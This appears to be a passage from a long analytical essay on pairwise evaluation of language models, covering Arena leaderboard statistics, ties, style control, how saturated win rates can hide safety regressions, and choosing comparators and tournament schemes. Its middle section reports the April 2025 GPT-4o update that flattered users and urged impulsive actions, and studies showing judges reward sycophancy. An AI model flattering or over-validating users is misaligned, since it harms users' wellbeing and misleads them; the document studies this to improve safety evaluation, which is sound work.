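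Selective testing could also change a rank, even if every vote is honest. Developers may test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena under codenames before choosing which to release. Suppose a developer tests five equally strong variants with 1,000 votes each. The standard error of each score is about 11 points, so on average the highest-scoring variant will appear about 13 points stronger than it is, which is half the distance between first and tenth place. Arena marks a score from such a test as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. The new votes should remove most of the error if they come to outnumber the old ones.

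### Ties

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues point out that the Elo system does not account for ties, although ties are a notable share of human votes. Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls the two models' scores together. This is reasonable if a tie means the models are equally strong, but Tang and colleagues found that ties are more common on easy and objective prompts and have little to do with the gap between the models' ratings.

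Tang and colleagues also tested whether ties should affect ratings. For each of four rating systems, leaving both ratings unchanged after a tie predicted battle outcomes better than the usual update, even though some of those outcomes were ties. The relative improvement was only 1% to 3%. They recommend that rating systems consider the properties of the prompt when updating scores.

Leaving out ties spreads out the scores of Arena's top models but does not make the models easier to separate. In mid-November, the gap between first and 29th place was 45 points with ties and 58 points in Arena's version of the table without them. Most of this increase comes from the arithmetic of removing ties. A 45-point lead means an expected score of 56.4%. If a quarter of the votes are ties, the stronger model must win 58.6% of the rest to reach that score, which corresponds to a 60-point lead. The first-placed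 model's confidence interval also widened, from 10 to 13 points either way, and the top eight models kept the same order.

The vote counts in the two tables imply that 23% to 26% of votes involving the leading models were ties, compared with about a third for models from 2024. Some recent votes come from a format Arena introduced in 2026 that does not record ties, so the lower share does not necessarily mean that voters now find it easier to choose.

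### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2

Models with nearly equal Arena scores can differ widely on other kinds of work. On Arena's page for November 22, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 1507 points and its Claude Fable 5.2 had 1502. On the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate was 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a gap of about 167 Elo points.

The effort settings differ, but they probably do not explain the contrast. Arena's text ranking uses Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 scored its 41.3% at high effort. If more effort improves chat answers, the maximum setting should help Claude Fable 5.2 on Arena.

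Random voter mistakes are not enough to explain it either. If Claude Fable 5.2 were also 167 points stronger than Claude Opus 5.5 on Arena's prompts, it would give the better answer in 72% of comparisons. If voters chose the wrong answer 20% of the time, it would still win 63%, a lead of about 95 points. Because random errors shrink a gap without reversing it, Arena's prompts must require different abilities, or its voters must value different things.

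The prompts appear to demand much less work. The median text task costs $0.24 with Claude Fable 5.2, while the median task on Arena's coding ranking for agents costs $33.11 and takes an hour. If Claude Fable 5.2's main advantage is keeping a long project on track, as the Remote Labor Index requires, a short chat will rarely reveal it.

The similar overall scores also average over differences between types of prompt. Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for creative writing but eighth overall and 14th on hard prompts.

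### Easy prompts and answers that voters cannot check

If easy prompts caused the crowding, harder ones should spread the models out. Arena introduced a category for hard prompts in May 2024. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how LMSYS used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check more than a million prompts against a list of criteria. Prompts met the criteria for specificity, domain knowledge and real-world application most often, and those for complexity and problem-solving relatively rarely. About 20% of prompts met at least six criteria. Llama only labeled the prompts, and the ranking still depended on visitors' votes.

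The hard prompts category does not separate today's leaders any better than the overall ranking does. In November 2026, the top 15 models in the ranking from Arena (2026) spanned 31 points on hard prompts and 34 points overall. Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.2 by 14 points on hard prompts. This result agrees less with the Remote Labor Index than the overall ranking does.

One possible reason is that the category is no longer very selective, since it accounted for 48% of all text votes by November 2026. Its criteria also describe the request rather than how often models fail at it. A detailed question about tax law may meet six criteria and still be easy for every leading model.

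In November 2025 Arena added a stricter category, Arena Expert, which selects prompts for their specificity and depth of reasoning. Arena reported that it separated models more sharply, but it contained only 5.5% of prompts, so its confidence intervals are about four times as wide as in the full ranking. The gaps between models would have to grow by the same factor for the category to distinguish them equally well. Even the much larger hard category has too few votes when Arena divides it further. In an English-only version, the first-placed model had 1,022 votes, a confidence interval of ±19 points and a rank spread of 1 to 13.

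Hard prompts may also fail to separate models because visitors cannot tell which answer is correct. People often ask for a proof or a diagnosis because they do not know the answer. On GDPval, specialists spent more than an hour on each comparison, which few visitors to a free website would do. If voters judge difficult answers mainly by clarity and confidence, a model that is right more often will gain few extra votes.

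In Arena's web development ranking, voters compare working web pages, and the results suggest that they can distinguish models when the output is easier to inspect. In the week of November 16 to 22, the top ten models spanned 81 points, about three times as many as on the text ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth, although no OpenAI model was in the top 15 for text. But web development is also harder than most chat, so this result does not show how much of the crowding in text comes from easy prompts and how much from answers that voters cannot check. Specialists could separate these explanations by judging a sample of the same text answers. If they also found most answers about equally good, the models would probably be close to equal on those prompts.

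Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1824 on web development and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1819, a difference of only 5 points. The gap between them on freelance projects did not reappear, even though web development is a more demanding task with a visible result.

The simplest explanation for the leading models' close scores in everyday chat is that they are often about equally useful. A request to rewrite an email or explain a common idea leaves little room for a better model to stand out. If so, the Arena scores are a fair measure of which model people prefer for such requests, but poor evidence about which model would complete a week of engineering work.

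### Style control

Models can also win votes through formatting and length, and small effects of this kind matter when the leaders' scores are so close. In an earlier version of Arena's text ranking, without style control, Xiaomi's best model was 11th with 1491 points. In mid-November, with style control, it was 31st with 1480 points, which is 11 points and 20 places lower. The tables are from different dates, so new votes and new rivals may explain part of the fall.

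Style control probably does not cause the crowding. The top 11 models spanned 35 points in the table without it and 30 points in the mid-November table with it. Both spans are small compared with the gaps on web development.

The adjustment also requires a judgment about what counts as style. If an answer is better because it includes a necessary warning, treating its extra length as style may give the model too little credit. Including length in the fit does not separate voters' preference for longer answers from their preference for the additional information in them.

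### Votes from converted direct chats

Arena has also tried to collect more votes and more demanding prompts. Since March 2026 it has converted 10% of direct chats, in which a visitor talks to one model, into battles between two randomly selected models. Votes from these battles began to count toward the rankings on May 12. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that the prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding and instruction-following requests. They also include the earlier conversation as context.

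The converted chats introduced two biases. Voters favored the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit. A single term can correct the average effect, but it will not fully correct a bias that is stronger for some companies than for others. Arena also discards the battle if the visitor skips the vote, so this format never produces a tie. A visitor who sees no difference either leaves no record or picks a winner.

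The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, which would help establish whether a 7-point lead is real. But even if it is, voters would still prefer the lower-rated model 49% of the time.

### Agent Arena

In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that relies less on votes. It records what happens when people use models as agents on their own tasks. Its signals include whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or try again, and how well the model responds to their instructions. This lets evaluators use evidence from long sessions that a voter would struggle to compare side by side. Arena has since derived a separate Alignment Index from the same kind of sessions.

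Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which combines several of these signals, shows a clear difference between the two Claude models. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 1487 points at maximum effort. Claude Opus 5.5 had 1380 points at maximum effort and 1315 at high effort. This 65-point difference between Opus 5.5's settings is more than twice the gap between first and tenth place on the text ranking, so comparisons between agents need to state the effort setting. The index combines signals rather than votes, so its points do not convert into win rates.

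Claude Fable 5.2's lead on the Coding Index comes mostly from signals other than task completion, which are praise relative to complaints, steerability and reliability in running commands. On task completion, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1346 points, Claude Fable 5.2 had 1338 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 1334. IT之家 reported a similar pattern across all agent tasks a week earlier, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33% for steerability and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 18%. The Coding Index and the Remote Labor Index rank the two models in the same order, but task completion, the signal closest to completing a project, hardly distinguishes them. Users may choose tasks that they expect a model to manage, and most strong models will complete such tasks.

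Behavioral signals can also become uninformative as models improve. Arena originally measured steerability by whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model earned no credit if it made no mistakes and had more chances to pass if it made many. The score for running commands had the same flaw, because it measured how quickly a model recovered from an error and ignored sessions without one. In autumn 2026 Arena changed both measures. It now assesses steerability on every turn it can judge and counts failures per command, so a model gets credit for avoiding mistakes.

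## How a high win rate can hide a safety regression

A safety regression occurs when a new version of a model behaves less safely than the old one. The new version's win rate can still stay at 97% or higher, for any of four reasons. The scale may be so compressed near 100% that a real decline barely changes the win rate. The affected prompts may be too rare to change the average. The judge may ignore the unsafe behavior or even reward it. Or the comparator may be so unsafe that a dangerous model can beat it.

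Only the compressed scale is saturation in the strict sense. The other three problems can occur at any win rate, although a saturated score can make them harder to notice.

### The compressed scale

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. An old baseline model gives a muddled answer with several errors. The previous version of the tested model names the dangerous combinations and explains what to do after breathing in the fumes. The new version leaves out the first aid advice. Both versions easily beat the baseline, so the evaluator records the same result for both. If the baseline were about as good as the previous version, the new version could lose because of the omission.

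Over many prompts, some of the weaker answers will lose, but the drop in the win rate is easy to miss. The broad decline in the earlier example lowered a 98% win rate by only 1.3 percentage points.

### Rare prompts in a large average

Suppose a model wins 97% of its comparisons with a baseline, and 1% of the prompts test whether it gives dangerous medical advice. In a new version, failures on those prompts rise from 2% to 40%. If every failure loses its comparison and nothing else changes, the overall win rate falls by at most

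0.01 × (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.0038, or 0.38 percentage points

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a 97% win rate is about 0.54 points, which is larger than the fall. Only 10 of the prompts test the behavior, and the expected number of failures among them rises from 0.2 to 4. Giving both versions the same prompts may not help much. If their results were independent, even two equally good versions would get different verdicts on about 58 prompts, so four extra losses would not stand out.

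An evaluator who drew separate samples would need about 34,000 prompts per version for an 80% chance of detecting this fall. If every prompt tested the behavior, about 20 per version would be enough. But if people sent the model a million prompts a day in the same proportions, the regression would increase dangerous answers from 200 to 4,000 a day.

A better matched baseline would not solve this problem. If the model won only half of its comparisons, it would already have been losing on about half of the prompts where it newly fails, so its win rate would fall by only 0.19 points, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A saturated comparison can hide even more of the regression, because a weak baseline's own answer may be wrong or dangerous, and an unsafe answer can then still win. Assuming that every failure loses therefore overstates the drop. If three quarters of the new failures beat the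 weak baseline, the win rate would fall by less than 0.1 points.

Failures cluster in particular kinds of prompt. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected ratings of 13 models' answers from at least 736 clinicians, who scored each answer from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. The share of answers that failed on harmlessness or accuracy was 0.5% in endocrinology, 3.6% in reproductive health, 38.2% in pathology and 89.9% for electrocardiograms.

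The electrocardiogram questions required models to interpret images, and the mix of models and prompts varied, so these figures do not show how dangerous each specialty is in general. But a single average would depend heavily on how many questions came from each specialty. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) likewise found gaps in particular categories of behavior even among the models with the best overall alignment scores.

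### Rare but serious errors

A win rate does not distinguish narrow losses from disastrous ones, as the GDPval results showed. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how much this matters by comparing Bradley-Terry scores with global scores, which rate each system separately against correct answers. In one experiment, six systems rewrote texts to reverse their emotional tone. Levtsov and Ustalov added long random strings to 5% of the outputs, then ranked the corrupted systems together with the six originals. An output won a comparison if it was closer to the correct answer, so the experiment needed no judge.

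The table shows results for three of the systems. Edit distance is the average number of changes needed to turn an output into the correct answer, so lower is better. The ratio of one system's Bradley-Terry score to another's is the odds that the first system beats the second.

| System | Edit distance, original | Edit distance, corrupted | Bradley-Terry score, original | Bradley-Terry score, corrupted |
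|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 162 | 273 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
| MICE | 230 | 384 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| Llama 2 | 274 | 438 | 0.095 | 0.078 |

Corrupting 5% of Crowd's outputs raised its average edit distance by 68%, or about 2,200 extra edits per corrupted output. In a pairwise comparison with a given rival, each corrupted output could add only one loss, whether it was slightly worse or absurd. Crowd's predicted win rate against the original MICE fell only from 72% to 67%. Among all 12 systems, corruption moved MICE from second place to eighth by edit distance, but only from fourth to sixth by Bradley-Terry score.

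Some global scores were just as insensitive. Crowd's chrF score, which measures overlapping sequences of characters, fell only from 81.3 to 80.0. In another experiment, Levtsov and Ustalov made toxic-comment detectors completely confident whenever they were wrong. Most of the altered models fell to the bottom on two global measures, but their F1 scores did not change. Bradley-Terry placed most of the original models above the altered ones, so it did reflect these errors. A global score therefore helps only if it gives serious errors enough weight.

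Levtsov and Ustalov see the stability of pairwise rankings as partly a strength, because a global score can underestimate a promising model that makes a few large errors. This is reasonable when a developer is choosing a model to improve further. But in a safety evaluation, those few large errors may be the most important result. Levtsov and Ustalov recommend using several metrics or filtering out extreme cases, but filtering could remove the outputs a safety evaluator needs to see.

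The study covers only three datasets and older systems, and real safety failures are less obvious than random strings.

### A judge that ignores or rewards the behavior

Adding prompts cannot reveal a regression that the judge does not penalize. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked model judges on Arena-Hard for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style and 0.727 for safety. Most models had nearly identical safety scores, perhaps because few of the benchmark's prompts raise safety questions.

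Feuer and colleagues then altered the best-performing model's answers. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A judge that scores this way would barely penalize a new version that was equally polite but more often wrong.

Training a small Llama 3 model on preference data raised its Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average score on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score rose from 43.9 to 48.9, so the higher Arena-Hard score hid a decline in knowledge, not in safety. The experiments used one benchmark and judges from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may be stricter about errors.

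Telling a judge to consider safety may not be enough. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) reports that 13 judge models rarely changed their evaluations when the context or the definition of safety differed from their own assumptions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were less reliable on subjective criteria and gave inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same answer.

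Human judges may reward harmful behavior such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of using the model again was 13% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

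Expert judges are less easily misled. Elhassan and colleagues examined about 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician voted and rated both answers. The clinician preferred the more harmful answer in only 4.0% of them. In 46.0% the preferred answer was no safer than the other, but in most of these the two answers were rated equally, and both may have been harmless. The larger problem is that a vote does not record whether the winner was safe. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models were not given identical prompts, so this gap is an imprecise measure of their relative safety.

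Saturation can also hide a judge's bias. Suppose a judge's preference for flattery multiplies a new version's odds of winning by 1.5. Against an equally strong comparator, the win rate would rise from 50% to 60%. An evaluator might mistake this for a real improvement, but would at least know that something had changed. Against a weak baseline, the win rate would rise only from 97% to 98%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

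On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI considers such behavior a safety concern because it can affect users' mental health and lead them to rely on the model emotionally.

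The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward during training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Most of the tests before release looked favorable. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version also seemed to like it. The company's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report from interviews with employees that users preferred this version,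 known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, however, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user data and released the update.

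OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked the signals to measure it in enough detail. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the model.

OpenAI changed the system prompt on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day. It then committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and harmful personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase and add sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

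Later releases included such measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, gpt-5-main's responses were sycophantic less often than GPT-4o's, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI added evaluations for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania. By November it was also using A/B tests to estimate how often models responded badly in sensitive situations, but the estimates had wide error bars because the tests were small and such responses were rare.

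The GPT-4o case shows that preference tests can miss a safety regression because users like the behavior, but it does not show a saturated win rate hiding one. OpenAI published no win rates for the update, and neither account suggests that the new version won nearly every comparison.

### An unsafe comparator

Even a judge that always prefers the safer answer can give a dangerous model a high win rate. Suppose the comparator gives unsafe answers to a share b of the prompts and the tested model to a share f, independently. A safe answer always beats an unsafe one, and the judge tosses a coin between two safe answers. When both answers are unsafe, the comparator's is worse and loses. The tested model's win rate is then

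win rate = b + (1 − b)(1 − f) / 2

| Comparator's share of unsafe answers | Win rate if the model is unsafe on 5% of prompts | Win rate if the model is unsafe on 50% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52.8% | 32.5% |
| 50% | 73.8% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 94.8% | 92.5% |

A tenfold increase in unsafe answers lowers the model's win rate by 20 points against the safest comparator but by only about 2 points against the least safe one, even though every prompt tests safety. The win rate against the least safe comparator is saturated because that comparator is so unsafe. The model still wins 92.5% of comparisons against it when half of its own answers are unsafe.

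The choice of comparator also affected how OpenAI's next model appeared, although the evaluation used absolute scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 Instant with two versions of its predecessor. These are the shares of unsafe answers in four categories, calculated from the scores that OpenAI published:

| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
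|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 21.8% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Violence | 17.1% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 26.0% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Harassment | 31.7% | 25.5% | 16.4% |

GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version in every category OpenAI tested, but slightly worse than the October version on sexual content, violence, mental health and emotional reliance. A comparison with the August version alone would have missed these regressions. The prompts came from difficult cases that existing models had handled imperfectly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

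The GPT-4o rollback raised a similar problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which was probably true compared with HH, but being less sycophantic than HH did not make it acceptable. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying".

### Evidence from saturated safety tests

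There appears to be no documented case of a saturated win rate hiding a safety regression. The closest evidence comes from tests that count each model's unsafe answers separately. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the two gpt-oss models generally scored within 1 to 2 points of o4-mini on OpenAI's standard set of requests for disallowed content. On a harder set based on real conversations, they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini. The standard set therefore hid a difference between the models, though here the newer models were mostly safer.

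In reporting its GPT-5 results, OpenAI described the standard test set as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for detecting incremental changes. On the harder set, gpt-5-main did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers reviewed the sexual content and judged the violations low in severity.

For threatening hate speech, OpenAI notes that gpt-5-main performed similarly to o4-mini, which scored 0.724. GPT-4o scored 0.867 in the gpt-oss card. If these scores are comparable, the share of unsafe answers roughly doubled, from about 13% for GPT-4o to about 28% for gpt-5-main. This estimate is rough because the gpt-oss card lists a different score for o4-mini, 0.795.

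OpenAI's comments on the standard set mention no regression in gpt-5-main, so an evaluator who used only that set might have missed the decline. Saturation may not be the only reason, because the harder set consists of longer, multi-turn conversations. The standard set might have missed these failures even if its scores had been well below the ceiling. OpenAI was still using the harder set for GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026.

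The claim that a saturated win rate can hide a safety regression therefore rests on the statistics and on an analogy with these absolute tests. A saturated win rate may be even weaker evidence of safety than a saturated absolute score. If 99% of a model's answers pass an accurate safety test, at most 1% of its answers to those prompts are unsafe by the test's definition. A 99% win rate doesn't limit the share of unsafe answers, because a model can win comparisons with unsafe answers.

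## Choosing opponents of similar strength

An evaluator can avoid saturation by choosing one better matched opponent for the whole benchmark or a new opponent for every comparison. A benchmark with a single opponent is easier to run and explain, but that opponent is close in strength to only some of the models.

### A newer baseline

An evaluator replaces an outdated baseline by obtaining answers from a stronger model and judging every tested model against them. In Arena Bench, an early automatic benchmark, Chiang and colleagues compared each model with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 350 prompts, presenting each pair of answers in both orders. Its successor, Arena-Hard, used stronger baselines.

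Old baselines stay in use partly because developers don't have to pay to generate their answers. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework for running model judges, supplies stored answers from gpt-4-1106-preview, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Developers who use these answers can also compare their results with older scores, but a current model may beat this baseline almost every time.

The baseline should be near the middle of the models being ranked in strength. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed this in an experiment with 22 baselines. That middle rises as models improve, so the evaluator needs a rule for replacing the baseline. One option is to replace it when the typical win rate against it passes 75%, before comparisons lose much of their information.

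### Several baselines

One baseline cannot be close to every model on a wide leaderboard. Suppose the evaluator can afford 750 comparisons per model and has three possible baselines, rated 300 points below the middle of the leaderboard, at the middle and 300 points above it. If the gaps between the baselines are already known, the standard errors are as follows:

| Design | Standard error for a model at the middle (Elo points) | Standard error for a model 400 points above the middle (Elo points) |
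|---|---|---|
| Middle baseline only | 13 | 22 |
| 250 comparisons with each baseline | 15 | 19 |
| 750 comparisons with the nearest baseline | 13 | 13 |

Dividing the comparisons equally helps the strong model a little and hurts the average one. Matching each model with the baseline closest to it in strength works best, but the evaluator must first know roughly how strong the model is.

Using several baselines also makes a ranking less dependent on the quirks of any one model. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, compared ten models with GPT-4o and separated 84% of the pairs, while Chatbot Arena separated all of them. The researchers suggest that Chatbot Arena's larger number of votes and varied opponents may both have helped, but their experiment does not show how much the variety contributes. They propose studying the use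 of several reference answers.

### The previous version as the comparator

Comparing a new version with its predecessor is an efficient way to detect a broad decline, but not rare failures. It can also miss a slow decline over many releases. If each version is 10 Elo points weaker than the last, it will win 48.6% of comparisons with its predecessor, and the developer would need about 9,500 comparisons to detect the change. After ten such releases, the total decline is 100 points, and about 100 comparisons between the first and last versions would be enough to detect it. Developers should therefore compare each new version with an older one as well as with its predecessor.

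Expert labels for each category of prompt are expensive, but cheap signals can reduce the number needed. In *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) combine correct-or-incorrect labels on a small random sample of prompts with signals available for every prompt, such as model judges' scores. Their method adjusts the estimate if the labeled prompts have unusually high signals. When 10% of prompts are labeled and the signals explain half of the variation in correctness, by their formula 100 labels are as informative as about 180 would be without the signals. They also extend the method to the gap between two models, but their experiments test only the single-model version.

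### Choosing each comparison in turn

An adaptive scheme uses the results so far to decide what to compare next. It starts with rough scores, which can come from another benchmark or a few trial comparisons. Suppose a new model's rough score is 1400 Elo points, with a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator has also measured models A and D at 1390, B at 1200 and C at 1000, each with a standard deviation of 10.

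The evaluator then estimates how much each possible comparison would reveal about the gap between its two models. A convenient approximation is

expected information ≈ ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v)

where p is the predicted win rate and v is the variance of the estimated gap on the log-odds scale.

| Possible comparison | Predicted win rate | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| New model against A | 51% | 0.058 |
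| New model against B | 76% | 0.043 |
| New model against C | 91% | 0.020 |
| A against D | 50% | 0.001 |

The best choice is to compare the new model with A. A and D are just as evenly matched, but the evaluator already knows the gap between them well, so another verdict would add almost no information. A scheme that chose pairs only for their even win rates would waste comparisons on pairs like this.

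After the verdict, the evaluator updates the scores. A win over A would raise the new model's estimate to about 1426, and a loss would lower it to about 1373. Either result would reduce the estimate's standard deviation from 100 to 96. The evaluator then recalculates the table and chooses the next opponent. If A stays close in strength to the new model, about 290 comparisons will bring the standard deviation down to 20.

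The scheme also needs a stopping rule, such as stopping at a chosen precision or when the budget runs out. The evaluator should not run an ordinary significance test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result. If two models are equal and the evaluator runs a 5% test after each of ten batches, the chance of declaring a false winner is about 19%.

### Tournaments and pairing by rating

Tournaments approximate this scheme without calculating the information from every possible pair. In a Swiss-style tournament, models with similar results meet in each round and no pair meets twice. In a knockout, the loser of each match drops out. For 20 models, the costs per prompt are:

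| Schedule | Comparisons | Matches per model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 190 | 19 |
| Swiss-style, five rounds | 50 | 5 |
| Knockout | 19 | 1 to 5 |
| One outside baseline | 20 | 1 |

Rough starting scores help a Swiss-style tournament avoid lopsided early matches. *Auto-Arena* (2024) takes these scores from MMLU, a set of exam questions, then updates Elo ratings as models debate one another and a committee of five models judges the debates. Its main experiment covered nine models and cost about $45.

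Pairing models of similar strength saves few comparisons when there are few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), which tests research agents, starts from a random order and updates Elo scores after each round. With six agents, four rounds cover 12 of the 15 possible pairs, so comparing all pairs would require only a quarter more comparisons.

Swiss-style pairing saves more comparisons when a new model joins a large leaderboard. Xu and colleagues' SWIM method uses the current Bradley-Terry scores to choose each opponent, much like a binary search. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model meets 5 opponents instead of 19. In repeated tests on random subsets of their models, SWIM's rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's almost as closely as rankings from all pairs did, and more closely than rankings from AlpacaEval's fixed baseline. Xu and colleagues did not test SWIM with the adjustment for answer length,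 which improved the rankings far more than changing the schedule did.

A binary search can misplace a model if an early result is wrong. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) therefore uses binary search only to find a rough position, then compares the model with its neighbors again.

Knockouts require few comparisons but provide little information about the models that lose early. In a 16-model bracket, half the models play only one match per prompt. The usual seeding method in sports also makes first-round matches less informative, because it pairs the strongest competitors with the weakest, and those results are the easiest to predict. A knockout may be acceptable to an evaluator who mainly wants to find the best model, but it is a poor choice for scoring every model accurately.

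*ArenaRL* (2026) compares tournament formats for training models. Each tournament ranks eight answers to the same prompt, and the ranking determines the reward. Models trained with a seeded knockout had an average win rate of 32.5%, compared with 32.9% for models trained on comparisons of all pairs. Swiss-style and double-elimination tournaments did worse. These results do not show which format ranks models best, because training can tolerate errors in individual rankings that would matter on a leaderboard.

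An evaluator can also skip the rounds and pair models with similar current ratings. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MTalk-Bench*, did this for spoken conversations, with human evaluators listening to pairs of anonymous answers. Every competitor starts at 1000, and each verdict changes its rating by

change = 4 × (result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A win over an equally rated opponent therefore adds 2 points. Such small steps limit the effect of a bad judgment, but they also make ratings slow to leave the starting point. A model that always meets opponents with the same rating as its own, all correctly rated, needs about 174 matches to close 63% of the distance to its true strength. Until then, pairing by rating will produce many uneven matches.

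In the human evaluation, the final ratings ranged from 938 for AnyGPT to 1049 for Step-Audio-Chat, with recorded human speech at 1006. Du and colleagues conclude that the benchmark distinguishes systems reliably only when the gaps between them are large.

### Choosing prompts as well as opponents

Prompts also differ in how much they reveal. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, choose both the pair of models and the prompt. Their method treats evidence as the winnings of a gambler. It places one bet that model A is better and another that model B is, each with a starting stake of 1. After a verdict on prompt x, each stake changes as follows:

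new stake = old stake × [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 + λ(y − ½)]

Here y is 1 if the verdict favors the model the gambler backed and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. The probability of drawing prompt x is p(x) in the intended test and q(x) under the method's own sampling. The ratio p(x)/q(x) corrects for choosing some prompts more often than the intended test would.

At λ = 1 and without prompt selection, a correct bet multiplies the stake by 1.5 and an incorrect one halves it. The method declares a winner when either stake reaches 20. A stake on the worse model does not grow on average, so its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. This guarantee holds however often the evaluator checks the result, so the evaluator can stop early without weakening it.

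Without prompt selection, separating two models should in theory take roughly 23 judgments when one wins 75% of the time, 600 when it wins 55% and 15,000 when it wins 51%. The method therefore uses few judgments on easy pairs, but it still needs many to separate models as close as Arena's leaders.

To gather evidence for one model, the method favors prompts on which people are likely to prefer its answers:

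q(x) is proportional to p(x) × r^π(x)

The exponent π(x) is the predicted probability that the model wins on prompt x. The base r rises with the size of the bet and equals 3 at λ = 1. Suppose a test has two equally common prompts, and the better model wins 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. The method then chooses the more decisive prompt 58% of the time, which reduces the expected number of judgments from about 23 to 21. Because the better model is unknown, the method mixes the sampling rules for the two models and gives more weight to the one with the larger stake.

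The most useful comparisons are between evenly matched models, on prompts where people clearly prefer one response. Even matching leaves the overall winner uncertain, but people can still have clear preferences on individual prompts. When they are nearly indifferent on a prompt, their verdict is mostly noise.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash to predict preferences from the text of the prompts and earlier verdicts. They tested the method on three collections of existing comparisons:

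- LMArena, with 140,000 human votes
- PPE, with 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena in more than 121 languages
- UltraFeedback, with 63,000 comparisons among 17 models

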